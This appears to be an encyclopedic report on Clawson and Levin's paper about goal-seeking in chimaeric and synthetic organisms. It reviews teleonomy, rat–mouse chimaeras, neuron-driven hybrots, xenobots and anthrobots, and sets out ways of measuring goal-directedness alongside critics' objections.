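# Clawson and Levin's "Endless forms most beautiful 2.0" on chimaeric and synthetic organisms

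## What the paper argues and where it came from

"Endless forms most beautiful 2.0" is an article by Wesley Clawson and Michael Levin in the *Biological Journal of the Linnean Society*, about goal-seeking in living things and in the new kinds of organism that bioengineers can make. It appeared online in 2022 and in print in August 2023. Clawson and Levin argue that evolved species are a small sample of the beings that could exist. They propose comparing all such beings by how they seek goals, regardless of what they are made of or how they came about. Their evidence comes largely from experiments in which biologists mix the cells of different animals, connect nerve tissue to machines, or take cells out of an embryo and watch what they build.

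Levin directs the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University. He trained first as a computer scientist and then as a developmental biologist, according to a profile by Thought Economics. Clawson earned degrees in electrical engineering and a doctorate in neuroscience before joining the centre in late 2021, according to the centre's biography.

The title comes from the last sentence of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), which ends "endless forms most beautiful and most wonderful have been, and are being, evolved". The "2.0" imitates software version numbers and suggests a second batch of forms, partly the work of engineers. The "2.0" seems to have been added late, since Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues (2022) left it out when they cited the paper in *Biological Robots*.

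### The special issue

The paper appeared in "Teleonomy in Living Systems", a special issue of the journal. The issue's editors, Richard Vane-Wright and Peter Corning, had organised a two-day online meeting called "Evolution 'On Purpose'" through the Linnean Society of London in June 2021. Their overview, *Teleonomy in living systems* (Vane-Wright and Corning, 2023), summarises fifteen papers with some commentary. It presents the issue as part of a growing movement to return purpose, goal-directedness and agency to the centre of biology without appealing to supernatural or non-material processes. The editors describe the contributors as evolutionary biologists and philosophers of science who seriously question whether the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century union of Darwinian selection with genetics, can account for the purposive nature of living things. A companion book from MIT Press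 contains eighteen more papers, including a chapter on morphogenesis by Levin alone.

That description fits Clawson and Levin only loosely. Neither trained as an evolutionary biologist or a philosopher, and their main complaint is that biologists study too narrow a range of organisms. Someone could accept the Modern Synthesis in full and still agree.

### From teleology to teleonomy

Teleology is explanation by ends or purposes. In Aristotle's standard example, the purpose of an acorn is to become an oak. Biologists have argued over such explanations for centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, mechanists tried to describe living things in purely mechanical terms, while vitalists thought that physical properties alone could not explain goal-directed organisation and added "vital forces" to explain it. Vitalism fell out of favour,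 and many biologists became wary of any appeal to purpose.

The biologist Colin Pittendrigh thought this caution had gone too far. In 1958 he complained that biologists were willing to say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. He offered the word "teleonomic" to describe end-directed systems without endorsing Aristotle's idea of the end as a cause. He claimed to have coined the word, though the psychologist Floyd Allport had used it in much the same way some twenty years earlier.

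Ernst Mayr, one of the architects of the Modern Synthesis, then narrowed the meaning of "teleonomy". He called a process teleonomic when a program directs it, such as the genetic program shaped by natural selection. Vane-Wright and Corning call this an externalist reading and regret its influence. They favour Pittendrigh's original sense, which they compare to the "internal teleology" of the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky.

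The definition of teleonomy matters to Clawson and Levin's argument. A clump of frog cells that swims around a dish has no ancestors that did so. Natural selection shaped its genome for making frogs. On Mayr's account, the clump can have goals only if it inherits them from frogs. A defender of Mayr could say that it does, since selection shaped the cells' beating hairs and their tendency to stick together. But for the clump to have goals of its own, its goal-directedness must come from its present organisation, however that organisation arose. Clawson and Levin need this internal sense of teleonomy, and the rest of this report uses it too.

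Clawson and Levin also take the idea of teleonomy further than their editors do. Vane-Wright (2023), in *Turning biology to life*, calls teleonomy a fundamental property of living systems that becomes apparent only in matter organised as a living thing. Clawson and Levin hold that engineers can also produce teleonomic agents from inorganic parts, and they ask whether very early life might have lacked teleonomy. On their view, then, life and goal-seeking could each occur without the other.

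The revival of teleology extends beyond this one issue. In *Autonomy and Development*, Rama lists the issue among several recent collections and finds the trend unsurprising, given that part of biology is moving towards an organism-centred view of life. Elsewhere in the issue, Babcock and McShea's *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (2023) argues that teleology is compatible with physical determinism, and traces scientists' aversion to teleology to ancient debates that treated the two as opposed. *Teleonomy and synergy* (2026) presents teleonomy and cooperation as forces that have shaped natural selection.

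Some philosophers of science think the enthusiasm for "teleonomy" is misplaced. They regard the term as a relic of a time when biologists were anxious to distance themselves from vitalists such as Hans Driesch and Henri Bergson, and they doubt that the concept has much to offer current research. They do not deny that what organisms do affects how they evolve. Their objection to the word is fair, but it matters less for Clawson and Levin's argument, which could refer only to goal-seeking, provided that goal-seeking helps researchers predict something.

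### Chimaeras, cyborgs, hybrots and biobots

A chimaera is one organism with cells from two or more distinct organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human/Non-Human Chimeras* (2009) defines it by the different embryonic origins of its cells. Most marmosets are naturally chimaeras, because marmoset twins exchange blood before birth and each ends up with some of the other's cells. The cells can also come from different species, as when biologists combine frog embryos with those of the axolotl, a kind of salamander.

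A cyborg is a living organism with working technological parts, such as a person with a cochlear implant. In a hybrot, living nerve tissue at least partly controls a robot or a simulated body. In Clawson's own research, for example, cultures of neurons interact with virtual worlds in a real-time feedback loop.

A biobot is a small moving body that researchers build from living cells removed from their usual developmental setting. The best known are xenobots, which are made of frog cells. Quanta Magazine's *Cells Form Into 'Xenobots' on Their Own* (2021) describes mobile clusters that assemble themselves from embryonic cells, look nothing like the bodies those cells normally make, and swarm in a dish.

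Morphogenesis, finally, is the process by which cells build and repair the shape of a body. An axolotl that loses a leg grows another, and the growth stops when the leg is complete. Clawson and Levin are interested in the stopping, and they treat the finished leg as a set point, a state that the tissue acts to reach and to restore after disturbance, much as a thermostat does with temperature.

### The argument in seven steps

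1. Life on Earth comes from one evolutionary history, and that history is full of accidents.
2. Familiar species build the same body so reliably that they hide how flexible their cells are.
3. Biologists cannot yet predict an organism's form from its genome.
4. To find the general rules of life, researchers need to make and study beings that never existed before.
5. Goal-seeking, problem-solving behaviour is what they can compare across all these beings.
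6. Bodies whose parts solve problems of their own evolve more easily, and people can engineer them more easily.
7. The work will affect regenerative medicine, robotics and ethics.

Some of these claims are much better established than others. The common ancestry of known life is as secure as any finding in biology. The role of accident is a matter of degree. A "frozen accident" is a chance outcome on which later evolution has built so much that changing it would be ruinous. Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes life on Earth as an "N=1 example", a sample of one, and compares generalising from it to testing a theory on the data that produced the theory. The sample does contain some repeated trials, since many lineages have arrived at similar solutions separately, as vertebrates and octopuses did with camera-like eyes. But these trials are less independent than they look, because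 the lineages share the same basic cell machinery and many of the same genes.

The claim about hidden flexibility is partly a point of logic. If frog eggs always develop into frogs, an observer cannot tell whether the cells follow a fixed routine or would have found another route if something had blocked them. To find out, the observer has to disturb their development. Experiments have shown that cells can do unexpected things in unusual surroundings, but whether to call this problem-solving is a matter of interpretation.

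Biologists cannot currently predict an animal's body from its genome alone, though they can often recognise what a genome will build by comparing it with the genomes of known animals, which Levin Lab calls cheating. The lab's example of a case where this comparison fails is the "frogolotl", an embryo of mixed frog and axolotl cells. Young axolotls have legs and young tadpoles do not, and although both genomes are available, nobody can predict whether the mixture will have legs.

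Critics of the comparison between organisms and machines point out that genes and traits do not match up one to one, and conclude that designing new forms of life is probably intractable for all but the simplest traits. Levin concludes instead that designers should stop working from the genes upward and influence what groups of cells are trying to build. The critics are right that designing a body gene by gene is difficult. Their argument does not rule out a method that leaves the details to the cells, but it does mean that experiments have to show that such a method works.

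### The space of possible beings

Clawson and Levin's case for making new beings rests on an idea they share with older work, that existing organisms occupy only part of the space of possible forms. In the 1960s the palaeontologist David Raup showed that a few numbers, such as how fast a coil widens and how steeply it descends along its axis, are enough to describe most coiled shells. Each combination of numbers is a point in a space, and a computer can draw the shell at any point. Real shells cluster in a few regions of this space, and much of the rest is empty.

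Clawson and Levin consider a far larger space, which contains all the bodies and minds that could arise from evolved parts, engineered parts or both. They stress that biologists can in principle mix any two biological systems in any proportion. Taxonomists have named about two million species, which gives about two trillion possible pairs (*n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* species). Varying the proportions, or adding a third species or a machine, would give even more combinations.

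A single evolutionary history can produce only a very small fraction of possible bodies. Offspring start from the bodies of their parents, so a lineage changes in short steps, and each intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. A body that would work well will never evolve if no chain of viable ancestors leads to it, but an engineer can build it without those ancestors. Levin told Scientific American, in *Synthetic Morphology Lets Scientists Create New Life-Forms* (2023), that studying natural organisms explores only "a tiny corner of the option space of all possible beings".

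The number of possible pairs is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show how many could live. Most of those two trillion pairs would presumably die at once, since an oak and a herring have no common way of building a tissue. An empty region may be one that evolution never reached or one where nothing can live. Levin and his co-authors take up a related question about minds in *Cognition spaces* (2026). They compare systems from single cells to groups of humans and AI systems, find clusters with large unoccupied regions between them, and argue that the gaps are not accidental. In some cases, researchers can find out whether a region is habitable by building a being that would occupy it and seeing whether it lives, and this is the best argument for building one.

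Such beings do not necessarily escape the sample of one. A xenobot has an ordinary frog genome, and its cells carry the same frozen accidents as any other frog's. It is useful because researchers can study old materials under new conditions, but a truly independent second sample would have to come from another planet or from life built from scratch. The claim that new beings are *needed* to find general rules is therefore a proposal about method. Researchers can also learn something about what is general from fossils, comparisons between distant lineages and computer models.

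### Goals, competent parts and forecasts

Clawson and Levin propose comparing such varied systems by their goal-seeking, which they treat as the property that remains comparable while everything else changes. Anatomy can't be the basis for comparison because a neuron culture in a virtual world and a swimming ball of skin cells have no organs in common, and ancestry doesn't work for anything with manufactured parts. They look for goal-seeking in several problem spaces. A problem space is the set of states that a system can move through on the way to a goal. For a mouse in a maze the states are positions, for regenerating tissue they are body shapes, and for a single cell they may be patterns of gene activity. The value of this proposal depends on whether observers can identify goals without reading them into the data.

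The claim about competent parts, an arrangement Clawson and Levin call a multi-scale competency architecture, is closer to an ordinary scientific hypothesis. *Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) describes the components at each level of a body, from molecular networks upward, as problem-solving agents. To see how this could help evolution, suppose a mutation improves an animal's jaw but also shifts its eyes out of place. If every cell followed fixed instructions, the misplaced eyes would be useless and the animal would die without passing on its better jaw. But if the surrounding tissue can still connect the eyes to the nervous system, the animal lives and selection can favour the jaw. The same tolerance also hides harmful mutations from selection.

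Engineers stand to gain for a similar reason, because they can give competent cells a simple signal and let the cells handle the details. Levin Lab reports that different ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane, can have the same effect on development as long as the resulting voltage is right. This is evidence that voltage is a useful control for some purposes. The idea that competent parts speed up evolution in general is still a hypothesis, and it is harder to test in living animals than the effect of voltage because lineages take many generations to change.

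The consequences Clawson and Levin describe for medicine, robotics and ethics are forecasts. In medicine, the distant aim is what Levin Lab calls an anatomical compiler, a system that would let a user specify the shape of an organ or animal and would then work out which stimuli would get cells to build it. Nobody has one, and the lab uses the idea as a reminder of how far off a real understanding of morphogenesis is. Clawson and Levin make a bolder forecast about ethics. They expect a cultural upheaval far greater than the controversy over Darwin's *Origin*, as people come to live among beings that fit no familiar category. Whether this happens depends on how many such beings people make and how capable those beings are.

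## Experiments with chimaeras, hybrots and bodies built from cells

Most of the best-known experiments of this kind predate Clawson and Levin's paper. The first robots run by cultured nerve cells date from the early 2000s, the rat–mouse chimaeras from 2010, and the xenobots from 2020 and 2021. The anthrobots came after the paper, in late 2023. Since then, researchers have measured which genes biobots use and put neurons into some of them.

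Accounts of this work often fail to distinguish three findings that each need their own evidence: that cells with an unedited genome can form an unfamiliar body, that this body behaves in a new way, and that the behaviour pursues a goal. A strangely shaped clump of cells may not move at all, and even movement does not establish a goal, since a clockwork toy can cross a table without having one.

### Mice with rat pancreases

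A mouse without a working copy of the gene *Pdx1* cannot make a pancreas and dies within about a week of birth. In *Generation of rat pancreas in mouse by interspecific blastocyst injection*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2010) injected rat stem cells into very early mouse embryos, many of which lacked a working copy. The rat cells mixed with mouse cells in most organs, but in the mutants they formed almost all of the pancreas.

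The foster mothers received 139 embryos and gave birth to 34 pups. In all ten mutant newborns that the team examined, rat cells formed all the tissue that makes digestive enzymes and hormones. Few of the mutants lived to adulthood. Two that did had pancreases made mostly of rat cells, released insulin in response to glucose and kept their blood sugar normal. The same group later grew mouse pancreases in rats. According to *Current progress in stem cell therapy for type 1 diabetes mellitus*, insulin-making tissue from those organs worked in diabetic mice for over a year.

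Rat cells can follow a mouse embryo's signals well enough to build a working organ. But both the body and the organ are familiar ones, and the researchers had to disable a gene to produce them. Mixing the cells also reduced survival, even though rats and mice are closely related. About 20% of the rat–mouse embryos reached full term, compared with about 50% of same-species mixtures, and the embryos with the most foreign cells tended to be malformed or to die.

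Of the mouse and rat cells, only the rat cells could become a pancreas. This description fits the result as well as saying that the rat cells found an organ missing and set out to supply it, and it is plainer.

### Would a frogolotl have legs?

Levin's question about the frogolotl concerns a more distantly related pair of species, of which only the axolotl has legs as a young larva. Knowing both genomes is not enough to predict whether a frogolotl larva would have legs, because the frog genome also contains what a body needs to build them, and tadpoles grow legs as they become frogs. The two larvae differ in when their cells start building legs and which signals trigger the process. A DNA sequence specifies the proteins that cells can make, but where and when cells make them depends partly on what the neighbouring cells are doing. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* illustrates this with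 frog skin cells, which help to make a tadpole in one setting and a xenobot in another, with the same DNA. In a frogolotl, each cell would receive signals from cells of a species that its ancestors never developed alongside. The axolotl cells might build legs by themselves, induce frog cells to help, or fail because the frog cells around them do not respond. The embryo might also die before any legs form.

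The rat–mouse experiment poses a smaller version of the same puzzle, with a known answer. Mice have gallbladders, but rats do not. Kobayashi's team found gallbladders in all four of the chimaeras they checked that were made by putting rat cells into mouse embryos, and in none of the eight made by putting mouse cells into rat embryos. The presence of the organ therefore matched the species of the host embryo. This gives a rough rule for predicting the next case, though it came from examining chimaeras rather than genomes. The rule is little help with a half-and-half frogolotl, which has no obvious host.

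Levin's question still seems to have no published answer. A single animal with or without legs would not explain much. To learn what determines whether the animal has legs, researchers would have to vary the proportions of the two species' cells and where those cells end up.

### Nerve cultures with robot bodies

*MEART: The Semi-Living Artist* (2007), by Bakkum and colleagues, describes an early hybrot that made drawings. They grew neurons from rat cortex on a grid of electrodes, and a computer translated the neurons' firing into movements of an air-powered arm that held pens. The computer sent electrical pulses back to the culture as feedback on what the arm had done. This showed that a dish of neurons and a machine could run together in a loop. The drawings are weaker evidence about the neurons than they might seem, because the engineers chose how firing became movement and could have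 used the same firing to steer a car or play a tune.

Kagan and colleagues, in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022), later tested whether a culture of neurons could improve at a task. They connected human and mouse neurons to a version of the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and the culture's activity moved the paddle. The culture received a predictable pulse after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss. If neurons act to make their input more predictable, as the researchers' theory held, the culture should come to miss less often. Rallies did get longer within about five minutes of play, but not in the control conditions. The study appeared in a journal the same year that Clawson and Levin's paper went online.

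Balci and colleagues (2023) published a protest against the word "sentience" in the title because they thought the evidence did not support it. Kagan's team had defined the word narrowly, as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. The experiment is relevant evidence for sentience in that sense, but not in the ordinary sense, which involves feeling something. A different word would have avoided the argument.

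In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (2024), Robbins and colleagues later trained small balls of mouse brain tissue to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. Most of the tissue samples balanced the pole better when a learning algorithm chose the training pulses than when they received random pulses or none.

These trained cultures are the best evidence in this section that the consequences of a system's behaviour can change what it does next. Experimenters can alter the feedback and see performance change, which is the right way to test this. But people chose the task and defined success. The cells are also neurons, which evolved for this sort of work, so we can infer little from their success about what skin cells can do.

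### Xenobots designed by computer

The first xenobots began as simulations. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, gave a computer program two kinds of virtual block, a passive one for skin and a contracting one for heart muscle. The program assembled random bodies, measured how far each one travelled in ten seconds, and repeatedly replaced the slow ones with altered copies of the fast ones. The team ran this process 100 times from different starting points. They then threw out designs that stopped working when the muscle's timing was noisy, and designs with shapes that living tissue could not hold, since clumps of cells tend to close small gaps.

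The team built six copies of one surviving design from frog cells, carving the tissue with forceps and a fine hot wire and adding cells that would become heart muscle. The copies moved across the dish in the expected direction, and they travelled less far when the researchers turned them upside down. The simulation had predicted both results. The second test was useful because its result makes it unlikely that just any lump of contracting muscle would have done as well.

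The cells had an ordinary frog genome, although the team had injected RNA to stop them from growing cilia, the tiny beating hairs that would have helped them move. A person carved the unfamiliar body to a computer's plan, so it doesn't show what frog cells build when left to themselves. Some of the reported abilities, such as carrying an object in a pouch, existed only in simulation.

### Xenobots that assemble themselves

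The xenobots of 2021 formed without being carved into shape. Biologists take cells from the top of an early frog embryo and leave them together in mild salt water, where they stick to each other, round up into a ball of skin and grow cilia. The ball swims for 10 to 14 days, until the food stored in its cells runs out. According to *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, Blackiston's team cut some of these xenobots about halfway through with a scalpel, and the wounds closed within 15 minutes.

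Several developmental biologists complained that there was nothing new here, because they have studied this tissue, which they call an "animal cap", for decades. Blackiston largely agrees. In *Biological Robots* he accepts that the simplest xenobots are animal caps, says that their swimming was already known, and compares their motors to windup toys. But he defends the engineering, in which he and his colleagues shape and layer such tissue for a purpose. Kriegman adds in the same article that the balls move as fast as young tadpoles, which glide on the same cilia.

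Levin gives a different account there. He thinks that other cells in the embryo normally force skin cells to lie flat as a barrier, and that without this constraint skin cells make a self-moving "proto-organism". Both accounts fit the observations so far. To make progress, Levin proposes that biologists register predictions in advance about what else such cells will do. Successful predictions that came from his view but not from the animal-cap view would be a reason to prefer his.

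### The dispute over replication

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues reported the most famous xenobot result in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021). They put 12 of the swimming balls, each made of about 3,000 cells, in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could stick together and develop into new swimming balls over five days. The experimenters moved these offspring to a fresh dish of loose cells, where they could make piles of their own.

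The process lasted one generation in four of five trials and two in the fifth. The offspring became smaller and fewer with each generation, until they were too small to swim. The team then used the same kind of computer search as before to look for a better parent and found a C-shaped body that collects cells in its mouth. Three trials with C-shaped parents lasted three generations on average and four at most.

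Kriegman's team called this "kinematic" replication, meaning that the parents make copies by moving outside material together, not by growing or dividing, and reported that no known plant or animal does it. Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?* quotes John Timmer, the science editor of Ars Technica, who objected that the offspring are not true copies and that the team had only found a way for mobile clusters of cells to organise other cells into smaller clusters. The Conversation's *Will self-replicating xenobots cure diseases, yield new bioweapons* says that xenobots replicate but do not truly reproduce, because the offspring contain nothing from their parents' bodies. The universities' announcement, Brown's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*, had used the word "reproduce" in its headline.

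The researchers can reasonably answer part of this objection. When they left loose cells in a dish without parents, no offspring formed, so the parents do cause the next generation. And their definition requires only functional copies, which the new balls continue to be for a generation or two.

Timmer still has a point, because the C-shaped parents had round offspring. Their shape, the one feature the designers had improved, did not pass to the next generation. The parent only pushes cells into a pile, and frog cells of this kind form a ciliated ball whatever pushed them together. The word "replication" is defensible if it means making more things of the same general type, but nobody has shown the kind of inheritance that would let better replicators spread by natural selection. Blackiston calls the process fragile and says that the investigator has to adjust several conditions carefully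 to get it at all. Levin speculated to Pioneer Works that fed xenobots might go on making piles indefinitely.

The strongest example of new behaviour among the xenobots is gathering loose cells into new swimmers, which no frog does. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the xenobots were trying to do it. The team had earlier seen them heap up inert particles in the same way, as a side effect of swimming around. Kriegman writes in *Biological Robots* that no xenobot reported by then had a known mechanism for using what it senses to guide its movement. A xenobot sometimes circles an object as if interested in it, but he notes that a blind bundle of motors does the same when tipped over. Blackiston says that the data do not support talk of cognition, and he asked Pioneer Works to avoid words such as "goal". Levin says that nobody had yet made claims about how much agency xenobots have, and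 that work to measure it was under way. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* lists their capacity to learn as unknown.

### Anthrobots

Anthrobots showed that the ability to form moving bodies like xenobots is not unique to frog embryo cells. In *Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, Gumuskaya and colleagues (2023) placed single cells from adult human airways in a gel, where each multiplied into a small ball over two weeks. The researchers then moved the balls into a thinner liquid, where the cilia came to face outward and the balls began to swim. *Tiny robots made from human cells can heal wounds!* (Pereira, 2024) gives their size as about 30 to 500 micrometres, so the largest are about as wide as a grain of sand. They live for roughly 45 to 60 days.

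Gumuskaya's team also scratched a gap in a sheet of human neurons in a dish and laid a cluster of anthrobots across it. Within about three days, neurons had grown back under the cluster and joined the two sides. It is unclear how the anthrobots caused this. They did not find the damage themselves, because the researchers placed them on it, and a sheet of cells in a dish is very different from an injured spinal cord.

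The experiment does show that adult human airway cells with unedited genomes can, surprisingly, form a free-swimming body. As with xenobots, the parts perform something close to their original function. In the airway, the cilia sweep mucus along a fixed surface. When that surface is free to move, the same sweeping moves the cells.

### Biobots in 2025 and 2026

Kriegman's remark that xenobots do not sense their way around may need some revision. *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality* (2025) compared gene activity in self-assembled xenobots and in frog embryos of the same age. A group of genes involved in perceiving sound and mechanical stimuli was more active in the xenobots. The researchers at first suspected that they had mislabelled genes for cilia, but they checked and had not. They also reported that xenobots changed how they moved when exposed to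 sound. This is evidence that xenobots respond to sound, but the response would have to steer them somewhere to count as the sense-guided behaviour Kriegman meant, and vibration can disturb a xenobot's swimming even if the xenobot does not detect the sound.

In *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat and colleagues implanted cells that would become neurons into developing xenobots. The neurons matured and grew connections, and the resulting "neurobots" were more active than ordinary xenobots and moved in more complicated ways. A feedback experiment like the one with Pong would be a good way to test whether neurobots can learn.

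It is much less clear whether xenobots in separate cultures signal to one another. The nearest evidence comes from whole frog embryos. *Embryos assist morphogenesis of others through calcium and ATP signaling mechanisms* reports that after researchers injured one embryo, waves of calcium activity appeared in uninjured embryos some distance away in the same liquid. Xenobots are made of cells from the same species, so they might do something similar. But they lack most of an embryo's tissues, and cultures in separate dishes would share no liquid to carry a chemical signal.

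Other groups have made progress with living muscle on artificial frames, which gives engineers much more control. Chu (2026), in *Powered by muscle cells, a paper-thin robot swims through watery maze*, describes an MIT robot that swims about four body lengths a minute, using muscle cells that twitch in response to flashes of light. Thompson (2026), in *Walking biohybrid robots combine embedded electronics with organic muscles*, reports that engineers at Northwestern University have made walking robots by threading conductive fibres through lab-grown muscle. The fibres both stimulate and monitor the muscle, so engineers have given these robots the feedback loop that Kriegman found missing in xenobots.

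## Whether goal-seeking can be a common measure of living and made beings

Clawson and Levin's proposal works only if observers can tell goal-seeking from mere movement. Engineers have had a way to do this since the 1940s, when cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, let them describe goals without referring to minds.

The usual example of goal-seeking is a thermostat set to 20 °C. If the room is at 17 °C, the error is three degrees, and the thermostat runs the heating until the error is close to zero. If someone opens a window, the error grows and the heating comes back on. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) build their account of agents on this loop. For them, a goal is any outcome that a system acts to bring about, whether or not it succeeds. Following the psychologist William James, they define intelligence as the capacity to reach the same goal by different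 means. In James's illustration, iron filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in their way, while Romeo finds another route to Juliet when a wall blocks him.

An experimenter can therefore push a system away from its supposed set point and see whether it returns, or block its usual route and see whether it takes another. The best test is to change the set point and see whether the system defends the new one. A thermostat passes the first and third tests, since it restores the temperature after someone opens a window and holds a new temperature when someone turns the dial. It fails the second because it has no other way to heat the room if the boiler breaks.

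### Scrambled faces and two-headed worms

In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin disturbed frog embryos so that the tadpoles had misshapen or misplaced jaws, gill arches and other facial parts. Over the next few months, the jaws and gill arches moved towards their normal shapes and positions, and the animals became largely normal frogs. A tadpole's face always rearranges itself as it becomes a frog's, but the misplaced organs took paths that they do not take in an undisturbed tadpole. They did not simply move a fixed distance in a fixed direction, which would have left a jaw that started a millimetre too far left still a millimetre too far left.

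In control terms, the set point is the normal arrangement of the face, the error is an organ's distance from its place in that arrangement, and the action is a movement that reduces the distance and then stops. The experiment rules out fixed movements, but it doesn't show where the tissue keeps the set point or whether anything in the tadpole measures the face as a whole. An organ might just keep moving until the signals from its neighbours reach a certain level. That would still be a control loop, but a local one that wouldn't require a plan of the frog anywhere in the tadpole.

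Newts are better than thermostats at reaching a goal when the usual means is unavailable. Levin and Resnik cite work from 1945 by the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser on newts with extra sets of chromosomes. The extra chromosomes make the cells larger, but the newt is still the normal size because it has fewer cells. Several cells normally form the wall of a kidney tubule, but when the cells are very large, a single cell can bend around on itself and form the tubule alone.

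The nearest thing to resetting a living body's goal comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a thin slice. *Looking for keys in model organisms* (2026) cites one set of these experiments when discussing how Levin's lab treats developing tissue as a cognitive agent. Néstor Oviedo and colleagues cut up worms and briefly exposed the pieces to a chemical that blocks the channels between neighbouring cells. Some pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again in plain water, they regrew two heads again, although nobody had edited their genes. Something other than the DNA sequence must therefore determine whether a worm regrows one head or two. Levin calls it a pattern memory. A sceptic could compare it to a light switch, which also stays where someone leaves it, but a switch doesn't rebuild missing parts as the worm does.

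The same description also applies to problem spaces that don't involve position or shape. Barium interferes with the movement of potassium through cells and makes a planarian's head break down. The worm then grows a new head that tolerates barium, after changing the activity of only a few genes.

| System | Problem space | Supposed set point | Disturbance | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Temperature | 20 °C | Open window | More heating |
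| Tadpole face | Position and shape | Normal frog face | Misplaced organs | Unusual movements |
| Newt kidney | Shape | Tubule of normal size | Very large cells | One cell bends round |
| Planarian in barium | Gene activity | A working head | Loss of the head | New pattern of gene activity |
| Trained mouse brain tissue | Position of a simulated pole | Upright | The pole tips | Changed nerve activity |

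Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, propose that reducing error in this way is a basic principle of cognition in natural and artificial systems. The rows do have the same form, but they differ in how well anyone knows the set point. The thermostat's set point is on its dial, and experimenters chose the one for the brain tissue. Biologists inferred the set point for the worm in barium from what the worm ended up doing.

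### Why competent parts might help

The multi-scale competency architecture is a stack of such loops. A cell keeps its own chemistry within limits, groups of cells hold a tissue in shape, and the whole animal looks for food. Levin and Resnik add that a collection of parts is an agent only if it has goals that differ in scale from those of the parts or lie in a different problem space. A cell in a regrowing leg can correct its own salt balance, but it can't be the right length for a leg, so if anything has that length as a set point, it is the tissue.

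Levin and Resnik say computer models have shown that evolution runs faster and more reliably with competent parts. In one model they cite, published by Lakshwin Shreesha and Levin in 2023, each virtual embryo was a row of cells carrying numbers, and its fitness depended on how close the numbers were to ascending order. In some runs the genes alone set the order. In others the cells could move to better positions before the embryo's fitness was measured, and even a slight ability to do this helped the population evolve. This ability also hid bad genes from selection, and selection then improved the cells' ability to rearrange themselves more than it improved the genes for the order itself.

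The simulation clearly demonstrates how the effect could work, but its programmers had the cells move towards the same order that it rewarded. Real cells may benefit themselves while harming the animal, as cancer cells do. The model shows that competence speeds up evolution when the cells' goals match what selection favours, but finding out how often they match requires studying real animals.

Competent parts should also save engineers effort, and Levin and Resnik propose judging a theory of a system by how much an experimenter achieves for her effort. Their best example is a one-day treatment after which a frog regrew a leg over the course of a year and a half. This is impressive because nobody knows how to direct all the cells in a leg individually. But a match can burn down a forest that has no goal of burning, so a large effect from a small cause is evidence of goal-seeking only if the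 result is much the same from different starting points and despite interference.

### Measuring how much goal-seeking there is

Levin's cognitive light cone is the largest region of space and time over which a system can pursue a goal. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it over seconds or minutes, whereas a person can work for something that will happen on another continent after she dies. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea because most measures of intelligence suit one sort of subject, such as rats or people, and a hybrot has no close relatives to compare it with.

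An experimenter would estimate a system's light cone by making disturbances farther away, or by delaying the system's chance to correct them, until it stopped responding. If closing a wound counts as pursuing a goal, a xenobot that closes its wound would have a cone extending less than a millimetre in space and about a quarter of an hour in time.

The size of a cone alone is a poor guide to sophistication. An automatic flood barrier that protects a whole estuary for fifty years would have a larger cone than a honeybee. It is also not obvious how to measure a goal in millimetres when it concerns gene activity. Levin uses other criteria as well. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), which set out the TAME framework, names three hallmarks of a self: pursuing goals, owning compound memories, and being the thing that rewards act on. Levin and Resnik list 26 characteristics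 of intelligence, from persistence to morality, and say that no fixed set of them is necessary or sufficient. These criteria give researchers plenty to test for, but they don't provide a way to rank an octopus against a neuron culture.

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, offer a single number that applies in any problem space:

search efficiency = log₁₀(cost of a random walk ÷ cost of the organism's own search)

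A score of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each extra point means it needs a tenth as many attempts. Suppose a worm in barium has 20,000 genes and must adjust the right five. There are about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ possible sets of five, so trying sets at random would take about that many attempts on average. A worm that succeeded in 100 attempts would score about 17.

But genes do not work independently. Suppose instead that the worm's cells switch genes on and off in 100 ready-made groups, one of which helps with barium. Picking groups at random would then take about 100 attempts, and the same worm would score 0, because the biologist has assumed a different blind search. Researchers can use the score to compare two systems when they agree on that baseline, but agreement is hardest for the unfamiliar beings that Clawson and Levin want to compare. They must also agree on the goal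 before calculating a score. A ball in a bowl reaches the bottom much faster than a random walk would, but few people would call it intelligent.

### Natural selection as the rival explanation

DiFrisco and Gawne, in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), think that talk of agency adds nothing to experimental biology. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains. The other requires mentally representing the goal, which only some animals with complex nervous systems can do. They deny that yeast, ferns and mammals share a third kind that biologists have overlooked.

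Animals often act against their own reproductive interests. Some insects that breed in water lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because the shine fools them. On DiFrisco and Gawne's account, this behaviour is goal-directed only because laying eggs on shiny surfaces used to put the eggs in water. Watching an individual can also mislead an observer about what is good for it. Males of *Antechinus*, a small marsupial, mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season. A biologist has to count offspring to find out whether this is adaptive.

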